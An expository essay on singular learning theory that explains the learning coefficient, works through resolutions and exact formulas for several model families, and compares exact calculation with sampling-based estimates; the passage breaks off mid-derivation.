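# Why exact learning coefficients are out of reach for realistic neural networks

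## What a learning coefficient is and how algebra computes it

The learning coefficient, λ, is a positive rational number that measures the effective complexity of a statistical model near its best parameters. In classical statistical models, it is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far smaller, because the weights can change in many ways without changing the function the network computes. The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. An algebraic procedure can in principle compute it exactly, which is unusual for a measure of complexity.

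Mathematicians have completed that procedure for a short list of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, three-layer perceptrons, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and deep linear networks, whose layers are matrix products with no nonlinearity between them. Nobody has an exact value for an image classifier or a language model in ordinary use. Some researchers expect to push exact calculation a good deal further. Others hold that real networks call for estimates by random sampling, and others doubt that the exact limiting value matters much for a trained network. Judging between these views requires knowing what the learning coefficient is and what the procedure involves, and a function of two variables is enough to show both.

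### Why neural networks are singular

Suppose that data come from a true distribution q(x), and that a statistician fits a model p(x|w) whose parameter w consists of d real numbers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model,

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx,

is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model reproduces the truth. The parameters at which K vanishes make up the true parameter set. If no parameter reproduces the truth, the parameters of least population loss (the average loss over the whole distribution, as opposed to a sample) take over that role, and one measures K from its minimum. For a network f(x,w) that predicts a quantity with Gaussian noise of unit variance, K is half the average squared gap between the outputs of the network at w and those of the true network.

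A model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in w. At a true parameter, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, so in a regular model K looks like a bowl around a single lowest point.

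Neural networks fail both. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, so each true parameter lies on a curve of true parameters, one for each value of α. K is zero along the curve, and the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks the matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial choice of weights. Other degeneracies occur only at some parameters. For example, when a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The set of true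 parameters therefore consists of curves and higher-dimensional pieces that can cross one another, and no bowl approximates K at the crossings.

### The exponent of a volume

Leaving the directions in which the Fisher matrix is zero out of the parameter count works if K is exactly flat in those directions, but not if K rises there more slowly than a quadratic. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives a function whose second derivatives all vanish at the minimum. By this count the model would have zero effective dimensions, although K changes as the parameters move.

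Watanabe's definition uses volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior distribution, of the parameters with K below a small tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know the same exponent as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

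For K = x² + y², the parameters with K < ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so m = 1 and λ = 1, the regular value d/2. For K = x²y⁴, λ drops to 1/4, and the region where K < ε lies along both axes and shrinks very slowly as ε falls. For K = x²y² on the square with x and y between −1 and 1, the area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing of the two axes. Replacing x² + y² by 100x² + y² makes the bowl ten times narrower in one direction but changes only c, so steepness does not affect λ.

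Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters in order to halve an already small error. In a regular model with d parameters, each parameter requires half an extra bit, so λ = d/2. In a singular model, some parameters require less than half a bit, and some require none.

The volume law matters to statisticians because of an integral. Bayesian model comparison rests on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed sample averaged over the prior, and physicists' usage gives its negative logarithm the name free energy, F_n, for a sample of size n. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe reviews the proof that

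F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where L_n(w₀) is the average negative log-likelihood of the sample at a true parameter and O_p(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded as n grows. A rough argument shows where λ comes from. Up to random fluctuations, the integrand is proportional to exp(−nK(w)). Parameters with K well above 1/n contribute next to nothing, and those with K below 1/n contribute fully, so the integral is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ) times a power of log n. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into λ log n minus the smaller log log n term. For a regular model the same formula has (d/2) log n in that place, which is the penalty in the familiar Bayesian information criterion, BIC.

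When the model cannot represent the true distribution, the expansion also requires that the second moment of the log-likelihood ratio be at most a multiple of its mean. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

### Hironaka's theorem and the reading rule

An equivalent definition of λ is the smallest z at which the integral of K^(−z) over a neighbourhood of the zeros of K becomes infinite. This is easy to compute when K is a monomial. Take K = u^k in one variable, with a volume element that carries a factor u^h. The integral of u^(h−kz) from 0 to 1 is finite as long as kz < h + 1, so it first diverges at z = (h+1)/k. With several variables, the integral splits into a product with one factor per coordinate, and it diverges as soon as any factor does. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal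 Likelihood Integrals*, states the general rule that λ is the minimum of (h_i + 1)/k_i over the coordinates with k_i > 0, and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum.

Hardly any K is a monomial in the parameters of its model. In 1964, however, Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem, the resolution of singularities, which implies that a change of variables can always make it one locally. The function must be real analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its convergent Taylor series, a condition that ReLU networks need not satisfy. Given such a K, there is a new space with coordinates u and a map w = g(u) back to the parameters, such that near every point lying over a zero of K

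K(g(u)) = a(u) · u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ ⋯ u_d^k_d, with a(u) never zero.

The Jacobian determinant of g, the factor by which the map stretches or squeezes volume, takes the same form with exponents h₁, …, h_d. Geometers call this form a normal crossing because the zero set consists of coordinate planes that meet at right angles. The map is one-to-one away from the zeros of K, but over the zeros it collapses whole curves or surfaces to points, which is how it can separate parts of the zero set that cross in a complicated way.

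The new space is generally curved and needs several overlapping coordinate patches, called charts, each with its own exponents. The reading rule then takes the minimum of (h_i + 1)/k_i over all coordinates in all charts. A function has infinitely many resolutions, and they all give the same λ and m.

One builds a resolution by repeating a step called a blow-up, which replaces a chosen centre, such as a point or a line, with the set of all directions leading into it. Two curves that cross at a point approach it from different directions, so blowing up that point separates them. Finitely many blow-ups always suffice, but the number of charts they produce becomes a serious problem for networks.

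### Resolving x² + y⁴

The function K = x² + y⁴ is zero only at the origin. Near the origin, it rises quadratically in the x direction and is much flatter in the y direction. K is not a monomial, so the rule does not apply yet.

Blowing up the origin of the plane replaces that point with the set of lines through it, which forms a circle. Two charts cover this set. One describes a line by its slope y/x and misses only the vertical line, and the other uses x/y and misses only the horizontal one.

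In the first chart put x = u and y = uv, so that v is the slope. Then

K = u² + u⁴v⁴ = u²(1 + u²v⁴).

The bracket is at least 1, so it never vanishes and K is already in normal crossing form. The Jacobian of the substitution is u, up to sign. The exponents for u are k = 2 and h = 1, so the rule gives (1+1)/2 = 1. The coordinate v has k = 0 and drops out, so the value for this chart is 1.

In the second chart put x = st and y = t. Then

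K = s²t² + t⁴ = t²(s² + t²),

with Jacobian t. Wherever s is not zero the bracket is harmless near t = 0, and the value is again (1+1)/2 = 1. At s = t = 0, though, the bracket vanishes, and a sum of two squares is not a monomial. The trouble sits at exactly one point of the new space, the one that stands for the vertical direction, along which K was flattest to begin with. Anyone who stopped here and read off the finished parts would report λ = 1 and be wrong.

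So blow up that point as well. It again takes two charts. In one of them put s = p and t = pq:

K = p²q²(p² + p²q²) = p⁴q²(1 + q²).

The Jacobians of successive substitutions multiply, so the first, t = pq, and the second, p, give p²q. The exponents for p are k = 4 and h = 2, with ratio 3/4, and those for q are k = 2 and h = 1, with ratio 1. The minimum ratio in this chart is 3/4.

In the other, put s = ab and t = b:

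K = b²(a²b² + b²) = b⁴(1 + a²).

The Jacobian is b · b = b², so b has k = 4 and h = 2, and the ratio is again 3/4. Every chart is now in normal crossing form. The smallest ratio in any chart is 3/4, and no chart has that ratio for more than one coordinate, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

The volume definition gives the same answer without any geometry. Let x = ε^(1/2)·X and y = ε^(1/4)·Y. The condition x² + y⁴ < ε becomes X² + Y⁴ < 1, a fixed region with an area of about 3.50, and the substitution scales areas by ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4). So V(ε) is about 3.50 · ε^(3/4), with no logarithm. At ε = 0.0001 the region is about eleven times as large as the disc x² + y² < ε, and at ε = 0.00000001 it is about 111 times as large. Watanabe also lists the rule that coefficients add when K is a sum of functions of separate variables. Here x² contributes 1/2 and y⁴ contributes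 1/4, but the K of a network seldom splits up this way.

A function of this form arises in a small mixture model in Kurumadani (2024), *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*. The model has two coins, each with an unknown bias, and an unknown probability of picking the first. Someone picks a coin and tosses it twice, and the true distribution is that of two fair tosses. If both coins are fair, the probability of picking the first makes no difference, so there is a whole line of true parameters. Biasing the coins in opposite directions, so that the average chance of heads stays the same, changes the distribution of the outcomes only to second order. K behaves like the square of that change, so it changes only to fourth order. In suitable coordinates K begins with a multiple of θ₁² plus a multiple of θ₂⁴, and Kurumadani obtains the same four entries, 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/4. The smallest,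 3/4, is the learning coefficient, whereas a regular model with three parameters would have 3/2. Kurumadani had to blow up along the line of true parameters, because the method would not have reached a normal crossing with the origin alone as the centre.

A factor of two can cause confusion when comparing published values. Watanabe writes the exponents of K, which are always even, as 2k_i, so the rule uses (h_i + 1)/(2k_i), which is the same number. But Lin also defines a threshold for an ideal, the set of all combinations of given functions f₁, …, f_r with analytic coefficients. When K is the sum of the squares of those functions, the threshold of the ideal is 2λ. For x² + y⁴, the functions are x and y², and the ideal has threshold 3/2. From here on, λ refers to K itself.

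### Global and local coefficients

In the example, K has a single zero, but a network's true parameter set extends through the parameter space, and the volume exponent can vary from point to point. The local learning coefficient (LLC) at a parameter w* is the volume exponent in a small ball around w*. The global coefficient λ is the smallest LLC over the true parameter set, because the region with the smallest exponent contains nearly all the volume as ε shrinks.

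Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one input, two weights, and one hidden neuron that raises its input to the power r (with r at least 2), so it computes b·a^r·x^r. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r), which is already a monomial, and K vanishes on both axes of the (a, b) plane. At a point with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, K behaves like b² and the local coefficient is 1/2. At a point with a = 0, the local coefficient is 1/(2r), which is also the global value. If the true function is anything other than zero, the zeros of K form a smooth curve and λ is 1/2, so the network's coefficient depends on the true function.

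Training ends at a single parameter, which may be far from the point with the smallest exponent, so Lau and colleagues use the local version of the learning coefficient. They define it at any local minimum of the population loss, even one that is not a global minimum, and show that it doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Measures of flatness based on second derivatives can change even when the weights of a ReLU neuron are simply rescaled.

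The LLC measures complexity relative to a particular parameterization of the model. In another example from the same paper, a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 mixes the identity function, in proportion w⁸, with a random lookup table, in proportion 1 − w⁸. At w = 1 the model computes the identity, and the coefficient is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table, K grows like w¹⁶, and the coefficient is 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is simpler, because a wider range of w values nearly produces it.

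### What the number is wanted for

The oldest use of the learning coefficient λ is in model selection, where the correct penalty for a model's size is λ log n. BIC uses (d/2) log n because it assumes that the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl around its minimum, which is not true of neural networks. With a million weights (d) and ten thousand data points (n), BIC's penalty is about 4.6 million, and Murfet and colleagues remark that by this criterion one should almost never adopt a deep network. Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer built a criterion, sBIC, that uses the correct penalty but takes theoretical values of λ as an input, so it works only where someone has derived them. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) replaces the derivation with an average over sampled parameters.

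The same calculation applies within a single model. If two regions of parameter space have equal loss but local coefficients that differ by 1, the region with the lower coefficient has a higher posterior probability by a factor of roughly n. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. A solution with a lower coefficient but slightly higher loss can also be more probable at small n, until the loss difference, which is multiplied by n, outweighs the coefficient difference, which is multiplied by log n.

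A second use of λ is predicting generalization error. When predictions are averaged over the posterior distribution, the expected excess loss on new data is λ/n to leading order. For K = x² + y⁴ that is 0.75/n, a quarter less than in a regular model with two parameters. This result does not hold for a single fitted parameter. Murfet and colleagues point out that the maximum-likelihood estimate has a different, generally larger constant in place of λ, and that nobody can compute the full posterior average for a deep network.

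Most of the recent interest comes from people who want to compare trained networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 images, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but their estimated LLCs differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling and could not calibrate the estimates, because the true LLC of a ResNet18 is unknown. They therefore rely only on comparisons between networks that differ only in the setting under study.

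## The case for extending exact calculation

In 2010, Lin reported that no program could compute a real log canonical threshold, and that statistical problems were too big for the programs that compute resolutions of singularities. Since then, mathematicians have solved several more families of models, and an algorithm from 2026 handles every polynomial in two variables. Given this progress, a family that looks out of reach today may need only the right simplification to be solved.

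The model families solved so far became manageable when researchers used the structure of the model to replace K with a much simpler function, which removed most of the work. Nobody who favors extending exact calculation proposes to run Hironaka's procedure directly on the original K of a large network. Exact answers can also reveal a formula where noisy estimates show only a trend.

### Replacing K with a simpler function

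K contains logarithms and an average over the data, and both make it awkward to resolve. The volume definition of λ allows one to discard them. Suppose that near a true parameter K lies between two constant multiples of another function H:

c₁·H(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ c₂·H(w), with c₁ and c₂ positive.

Every parameter with H below ε/c₂ then has K below ε, and every parameter with K below ε has H below ε/c₁. The volume V(ε) for K therefore lies between the volumes for H at tolerances ε/c₂ and ε/c₁. Multiplying a tolerance by a constant changes only the constant in front of the volume law, so K and H have the same λ and multiplicity.

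Lin applies this rule to models with finitely many outcomes, where outcome i has probability p_i(w) under the model and true probability q_i > 0. Expanding the logarithm in K to second order around a true parameter gives ½ Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)²/q_i. The first-order terms cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to one. K is therefore comparable to the sum of squares Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)², which is a polynomial if the p_i are polynomials in the parameters, as they are in many discrete models.

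The same rule also lets one replace the differences p_i − q_i with any other list of functions that generates the same ideal. The two lists have comparable sums of squares because each function in either list is a combination of those in the other with bounded coefficients. One can therefore subtract multiples of one function from another, drop redundant functions and cancel factors that are never zero, much as one simplifies a system of linear equations.

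For example, let K = (x + y²)² + (xy + 2y²)², where x + y² and xy + 2y² generate the ideal. Subtracting y times the first generator from the second leaves y²(2 − y), and 2 − y is not zero near the origin, so y² belongs to the ideal. Subtracting y² from x + y² leaves x. Therefore x and y² generate the same ideal, and λ is 3/4, as already found for x² + y⁴, but without any blow-ups.

The common zeros of the ideal form the true parameter set, but this set alone does not determine λ. For example, x and y vanish together only at the origin, as do x and y², but x² + y² has λ = 1 while x² + y⁴ has λ = 3/4. The ideal also determines how fast the functions grow away from their common zeros, which affects λ.

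Aoyagi (2025) proves a counterpart for networks that predict a quantity with Gaussian noise, in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. Let h(x,w) be the gap between the network's output and the true output. If h is a polynomial in the input x whose coefficients depend on the weights, then K is comparable to the sum of the squares of those coefficients, meaning that it lies between c₁ and c₂ times that sum. The average of h² is a quadratic form in the coefficients, and its matrix consists of averages of products of input monomials. If the inputs have a continuous, positive density, this matrix is positive definite, and its smallest and largest eigenvalues give c₁ and c₂. The problem then reduces to one about polynomials in the weights, regardless of the other details of the input distribution. Aoyagi notes that the result extends from polynomials to analytic functions.

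### The families already solved

Each family has still needed its own proof. According to Aoyagi, this is because the singularities of learning models usually form curves and surfaces rather than isolated points, and because the standard shortcuts, which calculate λ from the exponents of the monomials, often fail for them. Statisticians also cannot simply borrow results from algebraic geometers, because algebraic geometers have mostly studied the threshold over the complex numbers. The complex threshold of a single function never exceeds 1, but the real threshold of x² + y² + z² is 3/2.

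In 2005, Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger found learning coefficients for naive Bayes networks in which one hidden variable with two states influences a set of binary features. The same year, Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found them for reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with the coefficient matrix written as a product of two smaller matrices. This model is equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer.

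In the same year they also treated three-layer networks with a nonlinear activation function. In a network with one input, neuron k has incoming weight b_k and outgoing weight a_k. Expanding the activation in a Taylor series turns the condition for a true parameter into equations in the sums Σ a_k·b_k^n, one for each power n that occurs in the series. These sums come from multiplying a vector by a Vandermonde matrix, whose entries are successive powers, and Aoyagi named the singularities after it. Mixtures of normal distributions lead to the same type of singularity. For this type, some learning coefficients are known exactly and others are only bounded.

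A restricted Boltzmann machine is a probability model with a layer of binary visible units, a layer of binary hidden units and a coupling weight for each pair of visible and hidden units. Its probabilities involve a normalising constant that sums over all joint states of the units. Aoyagi's 2013 paper *Learning Coefficient in Bayesian Estimation of Restricted Boltzmann Machine* uses the ideal to eliminate this constant and then finds λ by repeated blow-ups. If there are more visible than hidden units and the true couplings are all zero, λ is half the number of visible units plus a quarter of the number of couplings. With 10 visible and 5 hidden units, λ is 17.5, while half the parameter count is 32.5.

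When all true couplings are zero and there are at least as many hidden units as visible ones, the theorem generally gives only a lower and an upper bound. When some true couplings are nonzero, it gives an upper bound, with exact values only for a single hidden unit or two visible units. Aoyagi remarks that applications usually have more visible than hidden units. The method also gave a shorter proof of Rusakov and Geiger's values and added a case missing from their list, which is some evidence that the reduction carries over from one model family to another.

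Later results cover linear networks of any depth (Aoyagi, 2024) and factor analysis (Drton and colleagues, 2025). Piotr Zwiernik solved tree models with hidden variables, and Drton and colleagues solved the Gaussian versions. Aoyagi extended the linear results to some ReLU networks, and Graziani calculated coefficients for certain polynomial networks. Kurumadani derived upper bounds for cases where exact values are harder to get.

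A function's structure can make it unnecessary to search for a resolution. *Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) treats products of linear factors in any number of variables. Each factor vanishes on a hyperplane, and blowing up the intersections of these hyperplanes, starting with those of lowest dimension, is enough to resolve the singularities. All the centres are therefore known in advance. An intersection of codimension c on which s factors vanish, counting repeats, contributes the ratio c/s.

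For x²y²(x + y)², λ is the smallest ratio of codimension to the number of factors that vanish. Each of the three lines has codimension 1 and a factor that occurs twice, so its ratio is 1/2. The origin has codimension 2 and all six factors vanish there, so its ratio is 2/6, which makes λ = 1/3. Kosta and Windisch provide a program that does this calculation with linear algebra.

### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

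Deep linear networks are the closest models to modern networks for which the learning coefficient is fully known. For a network with L weight matrices, K is comparable to the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the product of these matrices and the true product.

Let H₁, …, H_(L+1) be the widths of the layers, with H₁ the number of outputs and H_(L+1) the number of inputs. Let r be the rank of the true product, and let e_s = H_s − r be the excess width of layer s, the number of units beyond what the true function needs. Only the narrower layers affect the answer. Select the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest excess widths, where ℓ is such that the sum S of their excess widths satisfies

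S ≥ ℓ·e_s for every selected layer, and S < ℓ·e_s for every other layer.

Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to an integer, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. As Aoyagi restates the 2024 result, a network without biases has

λ = [r(H₁ + H_(L+1)) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ e_s²,

where the last sum runs over the selected layers. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The first term is half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r, which is what a regular model of exactly those matrices would have. The remaining terms are the price of the excess units, and they vanish if any layer has no excess. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by H₁/2.

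Take two layers of 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, with a true function of zero. All three widths are 2 and r = 0, so each excess width is 2. Selecting all three layers gives ℓ = 2 and S = 6, which satisfies the condition because 6 ≥ 2·2. Then M = 3 and a = 6 − 2·2 = 2. The first two terms are zero, and

λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 1.5,

with multiplicity 1. The network has eight weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 4.

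Counting dimensions explains the 1.5. The true parameters are the pairs with AB = 0, and in the largest family of such pairs both matrices have rank one. Choosing A takes three numbers, and choosing a B whose outputs A sends to zero takes two more, so this family has dimension 5 inside a space of dimension 8. K rises quadratically in the three remaining directions, and each contributes 1/2 to the exponent. Aoyagi's proof also rules out a smaller exponent where different families of true parameters cross, such as the point where both matrices are zero, which a count at ordinary points cannot do.

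The formula also shows that λ can stay constant as a network gets deeper. With L matrices of size 2 by 2 and a true function of zero, S = 2(L + 1), M = 3 and a = 2, and the terms in L cancel. λ is then exactly 1.5 at every depth of two or more layers, while half the parameter count, 2L, grows without limit. More generally, if all layers have width H and there are at least H matrices, λ is H(H + 1)/4. A network with 100 matrices of size 100 by 100 has a million weights and a coefficient of 2,525, where BIC would use 500,000. Estimates with an error of a few percent might suggest that λ levels off with depth, but they could not establish that it stays constant.

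### An algorithm for polynomials in two variables

All these results began with a particular family. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues instead fix the number of parameters at two and allow any polynomial with rational coefficients. Their algorithm uses the Newton polygon. Each monomial x^α·y^β in the polynomial gives a point (α, β), and the polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. The diagonal α = β enters the polygon at (δ, δ). In suitable coordinates, λ at the origin is 1/δ.

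For x² + y⁴, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The diagonal crosses the segment between them at δ = 4/3, so λ = 1/δ = 3/4. This graphical method gives λ without the two blow-ups and their charts.

The coordinates are suitable if no factor repeats too often. Keep only the monomials on the edge that the diagonal crosses, and factor that part of the polynomial. If some factor occurs more than δ times, the polygon gives too large a value, and one has to straighten the curve on which that factor vanishes. In slides for a 2026 conference, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues work through the polynomial

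y² + 2xy + x² + y³ + 4xy² + 3x²y + y⁴.

The edge part is (y + x)² and δ = 1. The factor y + x occurs twice, which is more than δ, so a change of coordinates is needed. Replacing y with y − x gives the edge part (y − x²)² with δ = 4/3. The repeated factor still occurs more than δ times, and replacing y with y + x² gives y² − 3x⁵, which has no repeated factor, with δ = 10/7. The answer is therefore 1/δ = 7/10. Stopping early would have given 1 or 3/4. This polynomial takes negative values near the origin, so it cannot be the K of any model, but the method does not depend on the sign.

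Alexander Varchenko introduced this procedure in 1976 for isolated singularities, and later mathematicians extended it to all analytic functions of two variables. However, the procedure may never stop. For example, it runs forever on K = (y − xy − x)², which is zero along the smooth curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Each substitution removes one term of this series and uncovers the next. The successive values of 1/δ are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach the correct answer of 1/2 but never reach it.

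Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solve this problem by bounding how long distinct roots can look like a repeated factor. Solving the polynomial for y gives several roots, each a series in x. If two distinct roots have the same early terms, the polygon shows them as one repeated factor. They derive the bound from the limited degree of the discriminant, a polynomial in x that vanishes wherever two roots meet. If the original polynomial has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, distinct roots differ before the exponent reaches (d_y + ½)·d_x. A factor that still occurs k > δ times at that stage is a true k-fold factor of the polynomial, so the algorithm stops and returns 1/k. In the example, both degrees are 2, so the bound is 5, and the algorithm returns 1/2 after five substitutions.

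The same bound limits the number of steps. The whole calculation takes on the order of d_x²·d_y⁴ arithmetic operations, apart from logarithmic factors, or d_y⁸·d_x³·(τ + d_x + d_y) bit operations, where τ is the length in bits of the longest coefficient. These are worst-case figures, and it is not known whether the bound on the number of steps is tight. All the arithmetic stays within the rational numbers, because a factor that repeats often enough to need a substitution accounts for more than half the roots on its edge. There can be only one such factor, so its coefficient must be rational.

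### Networks with repeated weights

To test the algorithm on networks, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues needed deep models with only two parameters. They used polynomial neural networks, whose activation function raises its input to a power r. Every layer has the same 2 by 2 weight matrix, with θ₁ + θ₂ in the top left corner, θ₂² in the bottom right and θ₁² in the other two entries. The true function is zero, and the coefficient is the local one at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The comparability rule turns K into a polynomial, the sum of the squared coefficients of the network's output.

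They compared the exact values with estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples parameters by taking noisy gradient steps on small batches of data. The results for r = 2 were as follows.

| Layers | Exact λ | Time, exact | SGLD estimate | Relative error | Time, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.047 s | 0.677 | 9.7% | 461 s |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.063 s | 0.154 | 38.4% | 430 s |
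| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.302 s | 0.038 | 64.5% | 421 s |
| 4 | 1/20 | 5.26 s | 0.014 | 72.0% | 473 s |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 220.2 s | 0.006 | 75.2% | 581 s |

The coefficient falls as the network gets deeper, and it falls faster for higher powers. With three layers it is 3/52 for r = 3 and 1/28 for r = 4. All twelve values that the algorithm computed fit the formula

λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

From one layer to two, the exact value falls by a factor of 3, while the sampling estimate falls by a factor of 4.4. The estimates alone would not have shown this discrepancy.

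Once the formula has been spotted, the comparability rule is enough to prove it. With one layer, K is comparable to (θ₁ + θ₂)² + θ₁⁴, which becomes x² + y⁴ when x = θ₁ + θ₂ and y = θ₁, so λ = 3/4. With L layers, multiplying the weight matrix by t multiplies the output by t^D, where D = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1), because the first layer's factor of t is raised to the power r L − 1 times, the second layer's L − 2 times, and so on. Three of the four entries of this matrix are squares, so they are never negative, and no nonzero matrix with that property makes the output zero for every input. The K of the deep network is therefore comparable to the D-th power of the K of one layer. Raising a function to the power D divides its λ by D, which gives the formula λ = (3/4)/D. The formula also gives the three values that the algorithm failed to compute within an hour, such as 3/484 for five layers with r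 = 3.

As the proof shows, λ falls with depth because the true function is zero and K becomes extremely flat around zero weights as the powers accumulate. In Graziani's two-weight network, λ is 1/2 for every true function other than zero, whatever the power. A low coefficient at zero weights therefore can't be used to predict the coefficient of a network that has learned something.

The comparison with sampling also has limits. The SGLD runs all used the same sampler settings, with five chains of 10,000 steps, and the method is sensitive to those settings. The two methods ran on different machines, so Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues call the timings indicative only. The exact calculation also loses its speed advantage as the polynomials grow. With four layers and r = 3, it took 1,173 seconds against 495 for sampling. Writing out the polynomial before the algorithm could start took 868 of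 those 1,173 seconds. In the three cases where the exact calculation ran past an hour, however, the sampler also failed, with numerical errors.

### What two parameters leave out

The restriction to two parameters is severe. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output has two weights, so adding a bias to the neuron puts it beyond the algorithm. ResNet18, the image classifier in Lau and colleagues' experiments, has about 11 million parameters. The networks with repeated weights satisfy the restriction only because every layer uses the same two numbers. A user must also supply a polynomial comparable to K. Polynomial networks provide one automatically, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that finding one for networks in general may need new techniques.

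Even with two parameters, the algorithm computes only a local coefficient, at one point with rational coordinates. The global coefficient is not much harder to compute in principle. At an ordinary point of the zero set, λ is 1/k, where k is the power of the factor that vanishes there, so only the finitely many exceptional points need to be checked individually. Some of those points may have irrational coordinates, which the algorithm does not yet handle.

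Going from two parameters to three is the larger obstacle. Varchenko's changes of variable do not extend readily to higher dimensions, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm there that avoids resolving singularities. For the complex threshold, such an algorithm exists in any dimension. It computes the function's Bernstein-Sato polynomial, a one-variable polynomial that comes from a differential equation, and the threshold is minus the largest root. This can take a great deal of computation, because the degrees of the intermediate polynomials may grow doubly exponentially. The algorithm also does not determine the real threshold. Morihiko Saito showed that minus the real threshold is a root too, but it need not be the largest, and no general method is available for telling which root it is.

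The algorithm is useful within its range. Scientists still work with two-parameter models, such as the Michaelis-Menten model of enzyme reactions, the Kimura model of DNA substitution and the Gompertz model of tumour growth, and the algorithm would apply to any of these for which someone finds a comparable polynomial. Researchers can also use exact values to test samplers. Kenji Nagata and Watanabe had already used theoretical values to study the precision of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the class of sampling methods Bayesians would normally use here.

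Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest extending exact calculation to large networks by freezing all but two weights and computing the coefficient of the remaining slice. Wang and colleagues (2025) already estimate coefficients of transformers, the networks behind language models, with some weights frozen, but they have no exact values to compare with. Other researchers have found that 40 to 90 percent of the variation along some training paths lies in a single plane. But the coefficient of a two-parameter slice can never exceed 1, however complex the network, because a coefficient is at most half the number of free parameters. A slice could therefore be used to test a sampler, but it would not give the coefficient of the whole network.

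## The case for estimating the coefficient by sampling

The exact algorithm handles two parameters, and only when a polynomial comparable to K is known. Most researchers who study trained networks have therefore stopped trying to resolve K and instead estimate λ from random samples. If they draw parameters at random, strongly favoring low values of K, the average of a suitably scaled K over those draws is close to λ. They can compute this average without resolving K or even writing it down.

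Watanabe proposed this approach in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* because λ depends on the true distribution, which a statistician with real data does not know. Even with a complete table of exact coefficients, the statistician would not know which entry to use. Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei later adapted the method to single trained networks with millions of weights.

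### An average that equals λ

Suppose we draw parameters w with probability density proportional to exp(−nβK(w)), where n is the sample size and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes the states of a system at temperature 1/β. The larger nβ is, the more closely the draws cluster around the zeros of K.

The volume law determines how often each value of K turns up. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of parameters with K below t is about c·t^λ, so the volume with K between t and t + dt is about cλ·t^(λ−1) dt. Each of these parameters has weight exp(−nβt). With T = nβK, the probability density of T is therefore proportional to

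T^(λ−1) · exp(−T).

The distribution of nβK doesn't depend on the constant c, the sample size or the temperature. It is the gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ). The gamma function Γ satisfies Γ(λ+1) = λ·Γ(λ), so the mean of nβK is λ.

In one variable the result is exact. Take K = w^(2k), for which the reading rule gives λ = 1/(2k), and write a for nβ. Integrating by parts over the whole line gives

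∫ exp(−a·w^(2k)) dw = 2k · ∫ a·w^(2k) · exp(−a·w^(2k)) dw,

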